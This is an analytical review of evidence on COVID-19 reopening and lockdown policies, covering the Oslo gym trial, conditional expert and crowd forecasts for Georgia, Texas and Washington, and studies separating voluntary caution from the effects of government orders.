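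After a month, 0.8% of tested participants with access had antibodies, against 2.4% of those without. Helsingen and colleagues urged caution about concluding that training protected people, and suggested that those without access may have exercised elsewhere under looser conditions. They had not tested for antibodies at the start, so some of the infections may predate the trial.

Valberg, Gran and colleagues (2022), four biostatisticians in Oslo, argued in *Letter to the editor regarding "Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway"* that randomisation has no real value when almost nobody in the study is infectious, and that the trial's results could not apply to places with more infection. Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues (2022) replied that the infection rate had been high enough for the government to keep gyms closed by law, and so was high enough to justify a trial. This is a fair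 defence, because the trial tested the place and period that mattered to a minister deciding in June 2020 whether careful gym use was dangerous to healthy adults in Oslo.

Valberg and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection, that one person's infection depends on other people's behaviour, so giving some people access can change what happens to the rest. Suppose that reopening every gym in Oslo raised R across the city from 0.9 to 1.1. Infections would start to grow among both gym members and everyone else, and a trial that compared individuals might find hardly any difference between its two groups. The Oslo trial measured the effect of letting one more person into a gym while nearly all other gyms stayed shut, not the effect of reopening them all. To measure the effect of reopening them all, researchers would have to randomise whole towns and track infections across each town.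 Haber and colleagues found no randomised trials, of towns or of individuals, among the 36 policy studies they reviewed.

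## What panels and crowds predicted about reopening three US states

States deciding whether to reopen in spring 2020 had forecasts but no trial to consult. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) report on 13 weekly surveys of infectious-disease modellers that they ran from 18 February to 11 May. They approached 72 researchers who had spent a substantial part of their careers building or interpreting disease models, and 41 took part, with 15 to 22 responding in any one week. State and federal health agencies received the combined answers every week.

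Most of the 73 questions were about what would happen, such as how many cases the country would have reported by Sunday. In each of the last three surveys, the researchers also asked how many new cases a day one state would report a few weeks later if it loosened its restrictions, and how many if it did not.

For Georgia, each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest value. McAndrew and Reich turned each expert's three values into a triangular probability distribution and averaged the distributions with equal weights (a linear pool). If an expert answered 300, 500 and 1,000, the distribution would peak at 500, but only 29% of the probability would lie below 500 and the median would be about 580. The pool's median therefore tends to be higher than the experts' most likely values when their ranges extend further above those values than below them.

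The table shows the pool's medians for the seven-day average of new reported cases, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| State and survey date | Week forecast | If loosened | If not loosened | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 27 April | 10–16 May | 1,044 (580–2,292) | 487 (273–1,156) | 2.1 | about 594 |
| Texas, 4 May | 7–13 June | 1,358 (734–2,732) | 825 (231–1,608) | 1.6 | about 1,780 |
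| Washington, 11 May | 1–7 June | 554 (263–1,053) | 332 (158–644) | 1.7 | about 315 |

McAndrew and Reich report each forecast's error as a percentage of the outcome. They don't report the outcomes, but these can be calculated from the errors. In Georgia, the forecast of 487 was off by 18% and the forecast of 1,044 by 75%, and only an outcome of roughly 594 fits both. The same calculation gives the other two outcomes.

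### What the ratios imply

The panel expected loosening to roughly double cases in Georgia and to raise them by about two thirds in the other two states. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) warns against treating the difference between such paired forecasts as a policy's effect, because confounding by indication can make mask mandates and lockdowns look harmful.

For reopening, the bias should be in the opposite direction. Governors are more likely to reopen when cases are falling, so news of a reopening is weak evidence that the epidemic is easing and should lower a forecast. The panel's forecasts went up instead, so the experts must have thought that loosening itself would raise cases, probably by at least as much as the ratios suggest.

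That is a large difference for Georgia in such a short time. If an infection takes ten days to appear in the reported cases, the cases of 10–16 May came from infections around 3 May, nine days (1.8 generations) after the state's gyms and salons reopened. For infections to be 2.1 times higher by that date, R would have to be 2.1^(1/1.8), or about 1.5 times as high. By Brauner and colleagues' estimates, completely undoing a stay-at-home order and a closure of high-risk businesses would raise R about 1.4 times (1 ÷ (0.87 × 0.82)), and Georgia undid them only in part. This is a rough check, because Brauner and colleagues warned against using their numbers for the lifting of measures.

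The Texas forecast looked further ahead, which gives a small change in R more time to compound. If the difference began with the state's next step on 18 May, R would have to be only 1.2 times as high to produce a ratio of 1.6. The experts may have had a ratio near two in mind each time, however far ahead they were forecasting.

### Did Georgia loosen its restrictions?

Scoring a conditional forecast requires deciding which condition was met. McAndrew and Reich compared Georgia's outcome with the forecast of 487, which assumed the state would not loosen restrictions, because Georgia extended its shelter-in-place order for people at high risk on 30 April. On that reading, the panel did well, with an error of 18%.

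The events of those two weeks don't fit this reading. The first businesses reopened on 24 April, and restaurants were allowed to follow on the 27th, the day the survey went out. On 30 April the Office of the Governor of Georgia (2020) announced that the order would expire that night "for most Georgians". Only elderly and medically fragile people had to keep sheltering, until 12 June. Associated Press' *Georgia shelter-in-place order to expire at midnight, governor says* (2020) described the reopening as among the most aggressive in the nation. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Transmission in Georgia, USA* (Wang, Siesel and colleagues, 2021), co-written by staff of the state's health department, treats 30 April as the day officials lifted the order.

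McAndrew and Reich describe the condition as Georgia reopening "several businesses", and the state had done that three days before any expert answered. Someone who took "loosened" to mean a return to normal could reasonably say that Georgia had not met the condition. Bars, nightclubs and live venues stayed shut until at least 13 May, according to the Georgia Governor's Office, and businesses that opened had to follow distancing rules.

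If 1,044 is the forecast to score, the panel's error rises from 18% to 75%. The outcome is still inside the 80% interval, but only about 14 cases a day above its lower bound, so the panel had given roughly a one-in-ten chance to a number that low. The panel also got the direction wrong. The state's seven-day average was 773 on 29 April (The Washington Times, 2020), so the panel expected reopening to push cases up by about a third, but they fell.

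The classification also affects the paper's general conclusion that forecasts were more accurate for the scenario closer to actual policy than for the alternative. With Georgia reclassified, that holds in two of the three states, and a result at least that good would occur by chance half the time.

### The crowd's answers for the same week

The crowd platform Metaculus joined the surveys in their last month. Its members had 30 hours to answer the same questions as the experts, and their forecasts went into the weekly report to the CDC. Two of the questions were about Georgia. One of them, Metaculus' *LRT 2.4* (2020), was about the average number of new daily cases from 10 to 16 May. The median of 78 forecasters was 712, with half of the probability between 526 and 988, and the question resolved at 659.

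Metaculus' *Counterfactual LRT 2.5* (2020) asked what the same number would be without the reopening. The median answer from 52 forecasters was 430, so the crowd thought that reopening would multiply cases by about 1.7, less than the experts' 2.1. Metaculus resolved this question as "Ambiguous".

The Georgia question could only sensibly be resolved with cases reported after reopening, because the state had already reopened some businesses when the question opened. No one could count the cases that would have occurred had those businesses stayed closed. The experts' forecast of 487 answers essentially the same question, and McAndrew and Reich scored it against the cases Georgia reported after reopening. Karger and colleagues think the lack of an answer to check forecasts against is a main reason forecasting tournaments have contributed so little to policy debates. To get around this, they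 score each forecaster on how closely she predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. This gives people a reason to work at a question that will never resolve, though the groups could agree and still be wrong.

Even the observed number was in doubt. The experts' errors imply about 594 cases a day and Metaculus used 659, for the same state and the same week. Other counts from that fortnight spread further:

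- Mariano (2020), in *Georgia's latest coronavirus news*, counted nearly 4,170 cases in the week of 11 May from public health data, or 596 a day.
- CNN, as quoted on the website of the radio station WIND, gave 669 a day for the week to 13 May from the Johns Hopkins count.
- The Washington Times, on 13 May, gave a seven-day average of 242.

The lowest figure is almost certainly an artefact. Wang and colleagues note that the latest days in such data are always incomplete because some cases have yet to be reported. Reason's *Don't Believe the Hype About Georgia's Dramatic Drop in COVID-19 Cases* reported that the governor's office conceded cases had not declined significantly. The smaller gap between 594 and 659 probably arises because the sources date cases differently. Georgia's health department placed cases on earlier dates as it learned more, while trackers such as Johns Hopkins counted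 them on the day the state announced them.

Scoring against 659 makes the "not loosened" forecast of 487 look worse, with an error of 26%, and the "loosened" forecast of 1,044 look better, with an error of 58%.

### Experts against the crowd

In its own comparison with the experts, Metaculus reached the opposite conclusion about Georgia from McAndrew and Reich. It compared the crowd's forecast with the experts' forecast of 1,044 and calculated an error of 58.4% for the experts. Across four questions with numerical answers, the experts' median forecast was off by 26% on average and the crowd's by 11%.

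Most of that gap comes from the Georgia question. The other three questions were about deaths by 9 May in the United States, Illinois and Louisiana. On those, the average error was 14.9% for the experts and 12.8% for the crowd, though the experts were closer on two of the three. Much of the crowd's apparent lead therefore depends on a ruling about what counts as loosening.

The crowd did better on questions that offered ranges for the national case count about a week ahead. It gave 43% to the range that turned out to be right for 3 May, against the experts' 27%, and 63% against 24% for 10 May. Over four range questions its Brier score averaged 0.30 and the experts' 0.66. (With several ranges on offer, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

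Metaculus left a fifth range question out of that average because its wording was faulty. The question was how many cases a tracking spreadsheet would show at 4 p.m. on 26 April. Some forecasters assumed it would include that day's figures by then, and others assumed it would still show the figures for the 25th. When the question is scored as its writers intended, the crowd gets 1.10 and the experts 0.73. Including it brings the averages to 0.46 for the crowd and about 0.7 for the experts, so the crowd still leads. But this is a handful of questions from a single month, and several are about the same national count a week apart.

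### Texas and Washington

Texas is easier to classify because it ended its stay-at-home order on 1 May and reopened further on 18 May. The outcome, about 1,780 cases a day, was well inside the panel's interval for a state that kept loosening, though the panel's median was 23% too low. The interval for a state that did not loosen ended at 1,608. It was the only one of the six intervals that did not contain its state's outcome.

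Reopening may not account for all of that miss. The Texas Tribune (2020) reported on 12 June that the seven-day average had been rising for two weeks and that hospital numbers had followed the same trend, which suggests that extra testing was not the whole explanation. It also said it was too early to tie the rise to any one cause. Restaurants and bars were open, Memorial Day had brought out large crowds, and people had been demonstrating against police violence every day for nearly two weeks. Experts answering on 4 May could not have known about the demonstrations, which might have taken place even if Texas had kept its restrictions. The forecast for Texas with its restrictions in place may have been too low, or it may have been about right for a summer without the protests.

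Good Judgment Open, a forecasting platform, asked its users about the same week in *What will the 7-day average number of new cases of COVID-19 be* (2020). The question opened on 4 May, the day of the panel's survey, and 172 people made 807 forecasts. Users forecast only what would happen, and a background note told them that Texas had begun to reopen. The final crowd forecast gave a 60% probability to the correct range, 1,350 to 1,800, and 40% to anything higher. The crowd had more information than the panel, because its final forecast dates from June, when most of the week's numbers were already public, more than five weeks after the panel answered. The panel's median of 1,358 was also in the correct range, eight cases above its lower end.

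Washington's question was more precise than Georgia's. It was about an "accelerated restart", in which every county would enter the second phase of the state's plan on 16 May. According to *Infectious-Disease Experts Think Washington State's Slow Reopening Will Mean Fewer Cases*, that phase allowed restaurants, hair salons and house cleaning to resume, and the state had already let five small counties enter it by the time of the survey. On 22 May the state decided to reopen 25 of its 39 counties. McAndrew and Reich did not count this as an accelerated restart, which is consistent with the question's wording, and the forecast of 332 for that scenario was off by 5%.

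"No accelerated restart" covers many possible policies. Washington would have met that condition whether it stopped at five counties or opened all but one. An expert who answered 332 had to average over these possibilities, weighted by their likelihood, so the number is partly a forecast of the governor's decisions. A comparison of 554 with 332 is therefore between one definite policy and a mixture of several.

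### Model projections for Georgia

Modelling teams also published projections for Georgia in those weeks, and most were much more alarming than the panel's. Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures* (2020) presented a simulator built with Georgia Tech. University of Georgia's *Study projects 1,500 additional deaths in Georgia following relaxation in social distancing* came out three days later. WJCT's *Savannah Mayor Says Reopening Georgia Attracts Visitors, Sends Wrong Message* (2020) reported two projections that accounted for the reopening, and Georgia Health News' *Georgia Tech model predicts jump in COVID cases, deaths* reported another.

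| Model | Assumption | Projected deaths in Georgia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and Georgia Tech simulator | Restrictions kept until July | about 2,000 | Massachusetts General Hospital |
| Hospital and Georgia Tech simulator | Restrictions lifted gradually over a month | over 23,000 | Massachusetts General Hospital |
| University of Georgia | Recent relaxation | up to 1,500 more by 7 June | University of Georgia |
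| University of Washington | State reopened | nearly 5,000 by early August | WJCT |
| Georgia Tech and Harvard | State reopened | 30,000 by late August | WJCT |
| Georgia Tech | Varying compliance with distancing | 6,100 to 17,900 by mid-August | Georgia Health News |

Georgia had recorded about 1,100 deaths by the end of April. Wang and colleagues count 3,005 deaths among the cases confirmed by 13 July 2020, and give the state's total on 9 July 2021 as 18,544. The two highest projections for summer 2020 exceeded even that 2021 total, which included a winter wave much worse than anything in the first half of 2020. The University of Georgia's figure implied about 2,600 deaths by 7 June, and the University of Washington's implied nearly 5,000 by early August. Both look high compared with 3,005 in mid-July, but not extremely so.

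The simulator's assumption about policy was fairly accurate, since Georgia lifted its restrictions in steps over about a month. Its assumption about how people would behave afterwards seems to have been wrong. Many businesses were slow to reopen, as WIND noted, and plenty of people stayed careful without being ordered to.

The University of Georgia's projections depended heavily on how much people moved around, which the team measured from mobile-phone data. Movement had fallen to 57% of its usual level on 11 April and was back to about 74% by the time the study was published. The team projected more than 280,000 additional cases and 20,000 additional deaths if movement rose to 80%. John Drake, who led the study, said that epidemics, unlike hurricanes, respond to what people do.

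The models disagreed even about what was happening at the time. The University of Washington model, produced by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), projected on 3 May that daily deaths in Georgia would peak on 30 May, as Physics Today reported. On the same date, a Los Alamos National Laboratory model gave 96% confidence that the state's daily cases had already peaked. Part of the difference came from assumptions about policy. The Los Alamos model assumed that some distancing would continue. According to CNN (2020), the IHME model had assumed since late April that distancing would relax on 1 May in Georgia but in no other Southeastern state.

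### How much the short horizon excuses

The best defence of the panel's Georgia forecast is that the rise it predicted may have come later. The forecast week ended 22 days after the first businesses opened, and delays in testing and reporting took up much of that time. KVIA's *A month after reopening, Georgia coronavirus cases continue slow and steady* attributed the decline in cases through mid-May to the earlier stay-at-home order, after which the average flattened at just over 500 a day. In Wang and colleagues' data, cases rose from about 620 a day in May (19,270 in total) to nearly 1,600 a day from 1 June to 13 July (67,646 in total). If the survey had asked about early July, the forecast of 1,044 would have looked too low.

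That later surge is poor evidence about April's decision, though. Georgia relaxed its rules again on 1 June, and it had been testing far more people since late April, which raises the count. Washington, which reopened much more slowly, also had a surge. *New report shows increasing COVID-19 activity in Washington state* (Washington State Department of Health, 2020) found that transmission was increasing in the east of the state at the end of May, just before the panel's forecast week. *COVID 19 transmission across Washington State* (Lavista Ferres, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the state's seven-day average had passed its March peak by 9 July. So the 5% error for Washington is also partly due to when the question closed.

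Georgia reopened only partly, and three states are too few to judge anyone by. Both points also weaken the paper's favourable reading. Reopening is normally partial, so a question that assumes either full reopening or none will usually end in an argument about which condition was met.

More states would not have fixed the larger problem, which is that only one of the two forecasts for each state can be checked against data. Suppose two forecasters both predict 600 cases a day if Georgia reopens, but one predicts 300 if it stays closed and the other predicts 600. The first expects reopening to double cases and the second expects it to have no effect, yet they get identical scores when Georgia reopens and reports 594 cases. Georgia's data therefore could not show whether the panel's 2.1 or the crowd's 1.7 was the better estimate, or whether both were far off.

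### Questions without a condition

The panel did much better on questions that asked only what would happen. In all 13 weeks, its 90% interval for cases by the end of the week contained the reported number. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the intervals were too wide. They may be right, although a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also get 13 out of 13 about a quarter of the time. The medians were 51% too low on average over the first four surveys and within 2.5% on average over the other nine. The experts got weekly feedback on their earlier answers from the fourth survey on.

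McAndrew and Reich ranked the linear pool, an average of the experts' forecasts, among the individual experts on the 44 questions they could score this way. It placed in the top half on 36 of them, and its average ranking was higher than that of any expert who completed ten or more surveys. Giving more weight to experts with better past scores did not significantly improve the forecasts, because the same people did not stay ahead from week to week.

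In mid-March, when the country had fewer than 100 reported deaths, the panel's pooled forecast already gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of 2020 and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. A model the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the epidemic by early August. The COVID Tracking Project counted 336,802 deaths by the end of the year. The panel's median forecasts, between 150,000 and a little over 250,000, were too low, but its forecast interval contained the final count in all five surveys that included the question.

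Policy could do very little to change the weekly case counts. Most people whose cases appeared by Sunday had caught the virus before the experts answered on Monday or Tuesday, so a good forecast depended on estimating how many people were already infected and how testing was changing, and hardly at all on predicting what governors would do. Deaths by the end of the year did depend on what governments and the public did over the following months. The panel acknowledged how little it knew about that total, giving an interval on 30 March with an upper end of 1.7 million.

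## People change their behaviour without orders

Deaths by the end of 2020 depended on the public as well as on governors. People stopped eating out and firms sent staff home before anyone required them to. A voluntary response is a change in behaviour that people or firms make because of the danger, without an order. Compliance is the further change they make only because of an order.

Voluntary and ordered changes in behaviour appear in the same data. If a restaurant's customers drop from 100 a day to 40 during a lockdown, the count doesn't show how many of the missing 60 stayed away out of fear and how many were obeying the order. To separate the two groups, a researcher has to estimate how many customers would have come without the order at the same level of danger. Some cases are also hard to classify. People who stay in on official advice are under no order, and people who learn from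 an order that the virus is worse than they thought may stay in after it ends.

Unlike weather forecasters, epidemic forecasters have to account for how people respond. Alessandro Vespignani, an epidemic modeller, told Northeastern University (2025) that people's precautions change how an epidemic spreads, whereas opening umbrellas doesn't change whether it rains.

### A small model with feedback

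Suppose that people become more careful as daily deaths, D, rise, so that

R = 2.5 / (1 + 0.01 × D)

With no deaths, R is 2.5. At 50 deaths a day it is 1.67, and at 150 it is exactly 1. Above 150, the epidemic shrinks and people relax. Below 150, it grows and people become careful again, so deaths settle at 150 a day if we ignore immunity. Suppose a government order cuts contacts by 30% on top of what people already do. R with no deaths falls from 2.5 to 1.75, and deaths settle at 75 a day.

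If the government then lifts the order, R rises to 2.5 / 1.75 = 1.43. A modeller who holds R there will project that infections grow about twelvefold in seven generations, or five weeks. In the model with feedback, people become more careful as deaths rise, and daily deaths end at 150, double their earlier level.

Delay complicates this, because people can only react to deaths that have already happened. The table shows infections in each generation after the order ends, measured by the daily deaths they will eventually cause.

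| Generations since the order ended | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 75 | 219 | 911 | 2,655 | 11,058 |
| Feedback, no delay | 75 | 141 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Feedback, delay of one generation | 75 | 185 | 136 | 155 | 148 |
| Feedback, delay of four generations | 75 | 219 | 532 | 116 | 6 |

With a delay of one generation, infections overshoot 150 and then settle. With a delay of four generations, which is about the real lag from infection to death, the model never settles. Infections climb for weeks while deaths look low, collapse when deaths rise, and then climb again. Real swings were milder, partly because people also react to case counts and hospital reports, which come sooner.

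In the model, R is 1 when deaths are steady, so contacts must be at 40% of normal (1 ÷ 2.5) with or without an order. With an order, people's own caution reduces contacts to 57% of normal, and the order reduces them further to 40%. Without one, caution alone reduces them to 40%, because twice as many people are dying and the public is more afraid. Someone trying to measure the order's effect by comparing phone-location data from two such places would find no difference in behaviour, even though the order had halved deaths.

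This result depends on the order adding its 30% to whatever people are already doing. If the order only forbids what frightened people have already given up, deaths settle at 150 with or without it. The overlap between what an order forbids and what people have already given up has to be measured.

### Sweden's missing catastrophe

Sweden had no lockdown in spring 2020, so its deaths can be used to test projections that leave out feedback. In *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity*, Gardner, Willem and colleagues (2020) simulated the whole population under the government's April policy and projected a median of 96,000 deaths by the summer, with a range from 52,000 to 183,000. Sweden had recorded about 5,300 by the end of June, about a tenth of the low end of that range.

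Voluntary caution is the most likely explanation for much of the gap, because too few Swedes had caught the virus by then for immunity to stop it. Part of the gap may also have arisen because the team assumed too high a fatality rate or growth rate, or because the government added a few measures, such as a ban on visits to care homes.

A lockdown might still have reduced deaths in Sweden. By the end of June, Sweden had about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Norway, which closed schools and many businesses in mid-March. The two countries also differed in how many infections travellers had brought home by then, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the lockdown. But the pattern matches the small model, in which the epidemic stops growing without an order, though at a higher level of deaths.

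Projections were often too high. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that several models that simulate transmission, including Imperial College's, substantially overestimated transmission even within four weeks. The probable reason, according to the paper, is that individuals and governments reacted to worsening conditions, which kept exponential growth from lasting.

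### Shops on either side of a border

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Goolsbee and Syverson tried to measure how much of the fall in American shopping came from lockdown orders. They used location data from about 45 million phones to count visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries between 1 March and 16 May 2020. Visits fell by about 60% from the start of March to the week of 12 April.

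Comparing weeks with and without an order suggests that orders cut visits by about half. But people were growing more frightened as the orders arrived, so Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people live and work. Illinois, for example, ordered people to stay at home on 20 March, and Wisconsin waited until the following week. In the Quad Cities, which straddle a state line, the Illinois towns had an order and the Iowa towns never did. Fear that spread through a whole zone would affect businesses on both sides of the line alike, so this comparison removes its effect.

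Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting zone that faced different orders, and estimated that an order reduced consumer visits by a little over 7%. The estimate was 7% in zones where one part never had an order, and 8% where only the timing differed. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and they attribute about 7 of those points to orders and most of the rest to people's own choices.

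Other patterns in the data also suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Visits fell further where there were more local deaths. They also fell by over 70% at the busiest businesses in each industry, against about 45% at the quietest, which is consistent with customers avoiding crowds. Orders still strongly affected where people went. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to food shops by 27%.

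Spillovers are the main threat to a border comparison. If people under an order drive across the border to shop, the gap between the two sides grows and the comparison overstates the order's effect. Goolsbee and Syverson found that customers did not travel further once an order began. They conclude that their estimate of 7% is, if anything, too high.

However, information can cross a border too. If an order in Illinois frightened people in Iowa, visits would fall on both sides, and the comparison would count the shared fall as voluntary, making the estimate of the order's effect too low. The check on travel distance can't detect this. The data also leave out employees and cover mostly shops, restaurants, personal services and entertainment, so an order's effect on offices and factories could be different.

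Many other studies from the first year report much larger responses. According to *COVID-19 lockdown policy and heterogeneous responses of urban mobility*, mobility fell by 65% with the national lockdown in France and by 76% after the quarantine in the Spanish city of Santander. These figures include any fall that would have happened without the orders. That part can't be separated out, because everyone in each country came under the rules at about the same time, leaving no similar places without an order for comparison.

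### What happened when orders ended

In May 2020 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order. The judges ruled on the legal powers of state officials, not on the state of the epidemic, which removes much of the confounding by indication that affects a governor's decision to reopen. *Did the Wisconsin Supreme Court Restart a COVID-19 Epidemic?* (2020) compared the effects of ending the order with those of imposing it less than two months earlier. Dave, Sabia and Safford (2021), two of whom co-wrote that study, summarise its findings in *The Limits of Reopening Policy to Alter Economic Behavior*. The order had increased staying at home and slowed the growth of cases, but its sudden end had little effect on movement or health.

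Part of their explanation is that people learned from orders in March how dangerous the virus was, but had formed their own views by May. Local rules may be another reason, since Dane County, which includes the state capital, and the city of Milwaukee kept their own orders after the ruling.

Goolsbee and Syverson found more symmetric effects, with visits falling 8% when orders began and rising 5% when they ended. But orders were lifted only near the end of the period their data cover, and their estimate of the effect of lifting them is imprecise, so the two results are compatible.

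On 10 March 2021 Texas became the first state to end its mask mandate and let all businesses operate at full capacity. Governor Greg Abbott presented this as a way to get people back to work, and President Biden called it a big mistake. Dave and colleagues found little sign of either benefit or harm.

Dave and colleagues compared Texas with a "synthetic" Texas, a weighted average of other states chosen to match it before the reopening. The states were drawn from 23 whose own rules did not change in the period. They built the average in two ways, one matching only the outcome on each earlier day and the other also matching characteristics such as vaccination and population density. The estimated effect of the reopening is the gap between the real and the synthetic Texas after 10 March.

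Texas hardly differed from the synthetic state. The share of people who stayed at home all day fell by about half a percentage point more in Texas, and this difference shrank towards zero under the second method. In the first two weeks, the estimated effect on visits was 0.1% for restaurants and 0.5% for bars. New cases fell from 23.3 to 13.2 a day per 100,000 people in Texas and fell similarly in the synthetic state over the five weeks. Claims for unemployment benefit didn't change detectably.

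A null result like this shows that the effect was probably not large, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Suppose the reopening raised R by 2%. If infections take ten days to appear in the counts, five generations would show up within the five weeks, and daily cases would be 1.02^5 times as high, an increase of about 10%. That gap would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between states. If R had risen by 10%, cases would have been about 60% higher, and the study would probably have detected the difference.

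The significance test is also hard to pass. Dave and colleagues treated each of the 23 other states as if it had reopened and measured its gap. Texas needed the largest gap of all 24 states to reach the usual 5% threshold (1 ÷ 24 = 4.2%).

There are also several reasons why a real loosening might have had little effect in that month in particular:

- Restaurants could already fill 75% of their capacity and bars 50%. A restaurant that is half empty is not affected when the limit rises.
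- Many businesses went on requiring masks, and Austin kept its own mask mandate.
- If people had been ignoring the rules already, ending them would change little.
- The share of adults who were fully vaccinated rose from 11% at the announcement to 26% by mid-April.
- Some people may have gone out more while others, alarmed by the reopening, went out less.

The Texas study is good evidence that loosening already fairly light rules during a vaccination campaign had no large effect within five weeks. It is weak evidence about the effect of a first lockdown. It is also weak evidence about lifting strict rules with no vaccine, the harder problem experts faced when they forecast Georgia's cases in April 2020.

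### "Behaviour changed anyway, so orders did nothing"

People sometimes take studies like these as proof that lockdowns were useless. The argument needs several premises, and they are not equally strong.

The claim that most of the change in behaviour came without orders is well supported for American shops. Visits collapsed before most of the orders began, and Goolsbee and Syverson's border comparison also supports the claim. They cite research on South Korea too, where jobs disappeared in the worst-hit regions without any large lockdown.

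The argument also assumes that places without an order show what places with one would have done otherwise. This fails if people learn from other places' orders. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* notes that households may read a lockdown as a signal of how severe the outbreak is, whether or not anyone enforces it. Tokyo, where lockdowns were voluntary, provides some evidence. *Influence of trip distance and population density on intra-city mobility patterns* found that the lockdowns there made people more sensitive to the risk of infection, though the effect weakened over the following year. If an order works by informing people, its effect would look like voluntary caution in the data.

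A small change in average behaviour might mean a small change in infections if everyone changed by the same amount, but orders may matter most for the people least willing to be careful. Suppose that 90% of people cut their contacts to 30% of normal on their own, and the other 10% change nothing. Average contacts are then 37% of normal. If an order brings the remaining 10% down to 30%, the average falls by seven percentage points, about as much as Goolsbee and Syverson attribute to orders.

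R falls much further than that, because people with many contacts are both more likely to catch the virus and likely to pass it to more people. If people mix at random in proportion to their contacts, R is proportional to the average of the squared contacts divided by the average contacts. In this example, the order reduces R from 0.181 ÷ 0.37 = 0.49 of its normal value to 0.30. With a normal R of 2.5, that is a fall from 1.2 to 0.75, and a growing epidemic starts to shrink. The example generously assumes that the reluctant 10% obey perfectly, but a partial effect could still bring R below 1.

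Counts of customers visiting shops also miss some of the effects of orders. An employee who is afraid of catching the virus can't easily stay at home if her workplace stays open. An order that closes it lets her do so.

Finally, the argument holds only if people's own caution is sufficient, and Syverson himself thinks it isn't. Chicago Booth's *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse* reports his view that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, and don't fully count the harm of infecting others. He therefore sees an economic case for restrictions that go beyond the precautions people choose.

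None of this shows that any particular order did more good than harm. But the evidence on shop visits weakens a common claim against orders, that they caused the economic collapse. If orders explain only 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell, lifting them couldn't restore much of the lost business while people were still afraid. Forecasts of a reopening boom and forecasts of a catastrophe without a lockdown are both mistaken when they ignore how fear changes behaviour.

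### Forecasting with the response built in

If people reliably react to danger, a model that includes their reaction should forecast better. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) tested this with 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts came from 61 models and were made between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead. Models that only extended patterns in past data did well over the first few weeks, but models that simulate transmission did better on average beyond four or five weeks.

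Rahmandad and colleagues then built a deliberately simple model of their own. It tracks people moving from susceptible to exposed, infectious and removed, and lowers transmission as the perceived risk of death rises. The formula is almost the same as in the small model above, except that people react after a delay and the strength of the reaction varies by state. They fitted the model on 46 dates, using only the data up to each date, and then removed one feature at a time. The full model ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead and beat the median of all the models, but it did significantly worse than that median without the behavioural response.

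Their work also explains why a naive forecast that deaths will stay at last week's level for the next month beat many of the hub's models. The feedback keeps pulling R back towards 1, where deaths stay constant, and the naive forecast captures this without modelling behaviour.

Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the events it forecast, and they acknowledge that they probably benefited from knowing how the epidemic went. Epidemics in different states rose and fell together, so the thousands of forecasts provide far fewer independent tests. The data also end before the Delta variant and most of the effect of vaccination.

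*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) found more mixed results across countries. It fitted three models to the first wave in nine places, including London, New York, Jakarta and Bogotá, and forecast deaths four weeks ahead. One model based changes in behaviour on Google's mobility data. Another moved people in and out of a risk-averse group as deaths rose and fell. The third reduced transmission using a formula like the one in the small model, with an extra term for total deaths so far.

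The table gives each model's median score relative to a forecast of no change, where lower is better.

| How the model represents behaviour | Relative score | Forecasts better than no change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse group | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Mobility data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Formula based on deaths | 0.83 | 58% |

Surprisingly, mobility data didn't give the best forecasts overall. They describe the past, so the forecaster has to assume that movement will stay as it was last week. A model with its own rule for behaviour can let behaviour change during the forecast. However, the mobility model was significantly better in Chicago, London and New York.

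The models forecast well but disagreed about the epidemic. All three fitted the same deaths in Santiago de Chile, but the mobility model estimated a basic reproduction number of 4.20, while the other two estimated 1.87 and 1.77. More importantly for policy, none of them separates voluntary changes in behaviour from ordered ones. A model can predict that contacts will fall when deaths rise without showing what would happen if the government did not act.

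Later work has the same limitation. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, treat caution as a game in which people weigh the risk of infection against the burden of staying away from others. They inferred the strength of these incentives from 120 days of hospital data in four US states. Adding behaviour to the model cut the typical error of 60- and 90-day forecasts by 31% to 56% in Texas, Arizona and California. It made no clear difference in Colorado, where the assumed seasonal change in transmission was enough to produce the next wave.

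The comparison is a weak test of the new model, because the model without behaviour predicted that infections would fade away in the three states where the new model did better. Hong and colleagues also don't model government mandates, so any effect of an order appears as a change in people's incentives. They cite a 2024 review which found that only 25% of COVID-19 models that included behaviour had compared their forecasts with data.

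*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its model multiplies a baseline transmission rate by separate factors for policy, media coverage and people's own reaction to risk, so a user can change the policy and leave the rest of the model in place. Wang and colleagues tested its forecasts on real outbreaks, including one on a cruise ship, but they tested its answers to "what if" questions only on simulated epidemics, where they knew the correct answers because they had built the simulations. Those tests can't show whether the model would separate the effects of fear and obedience to orders in real data, where both rise in the same week.

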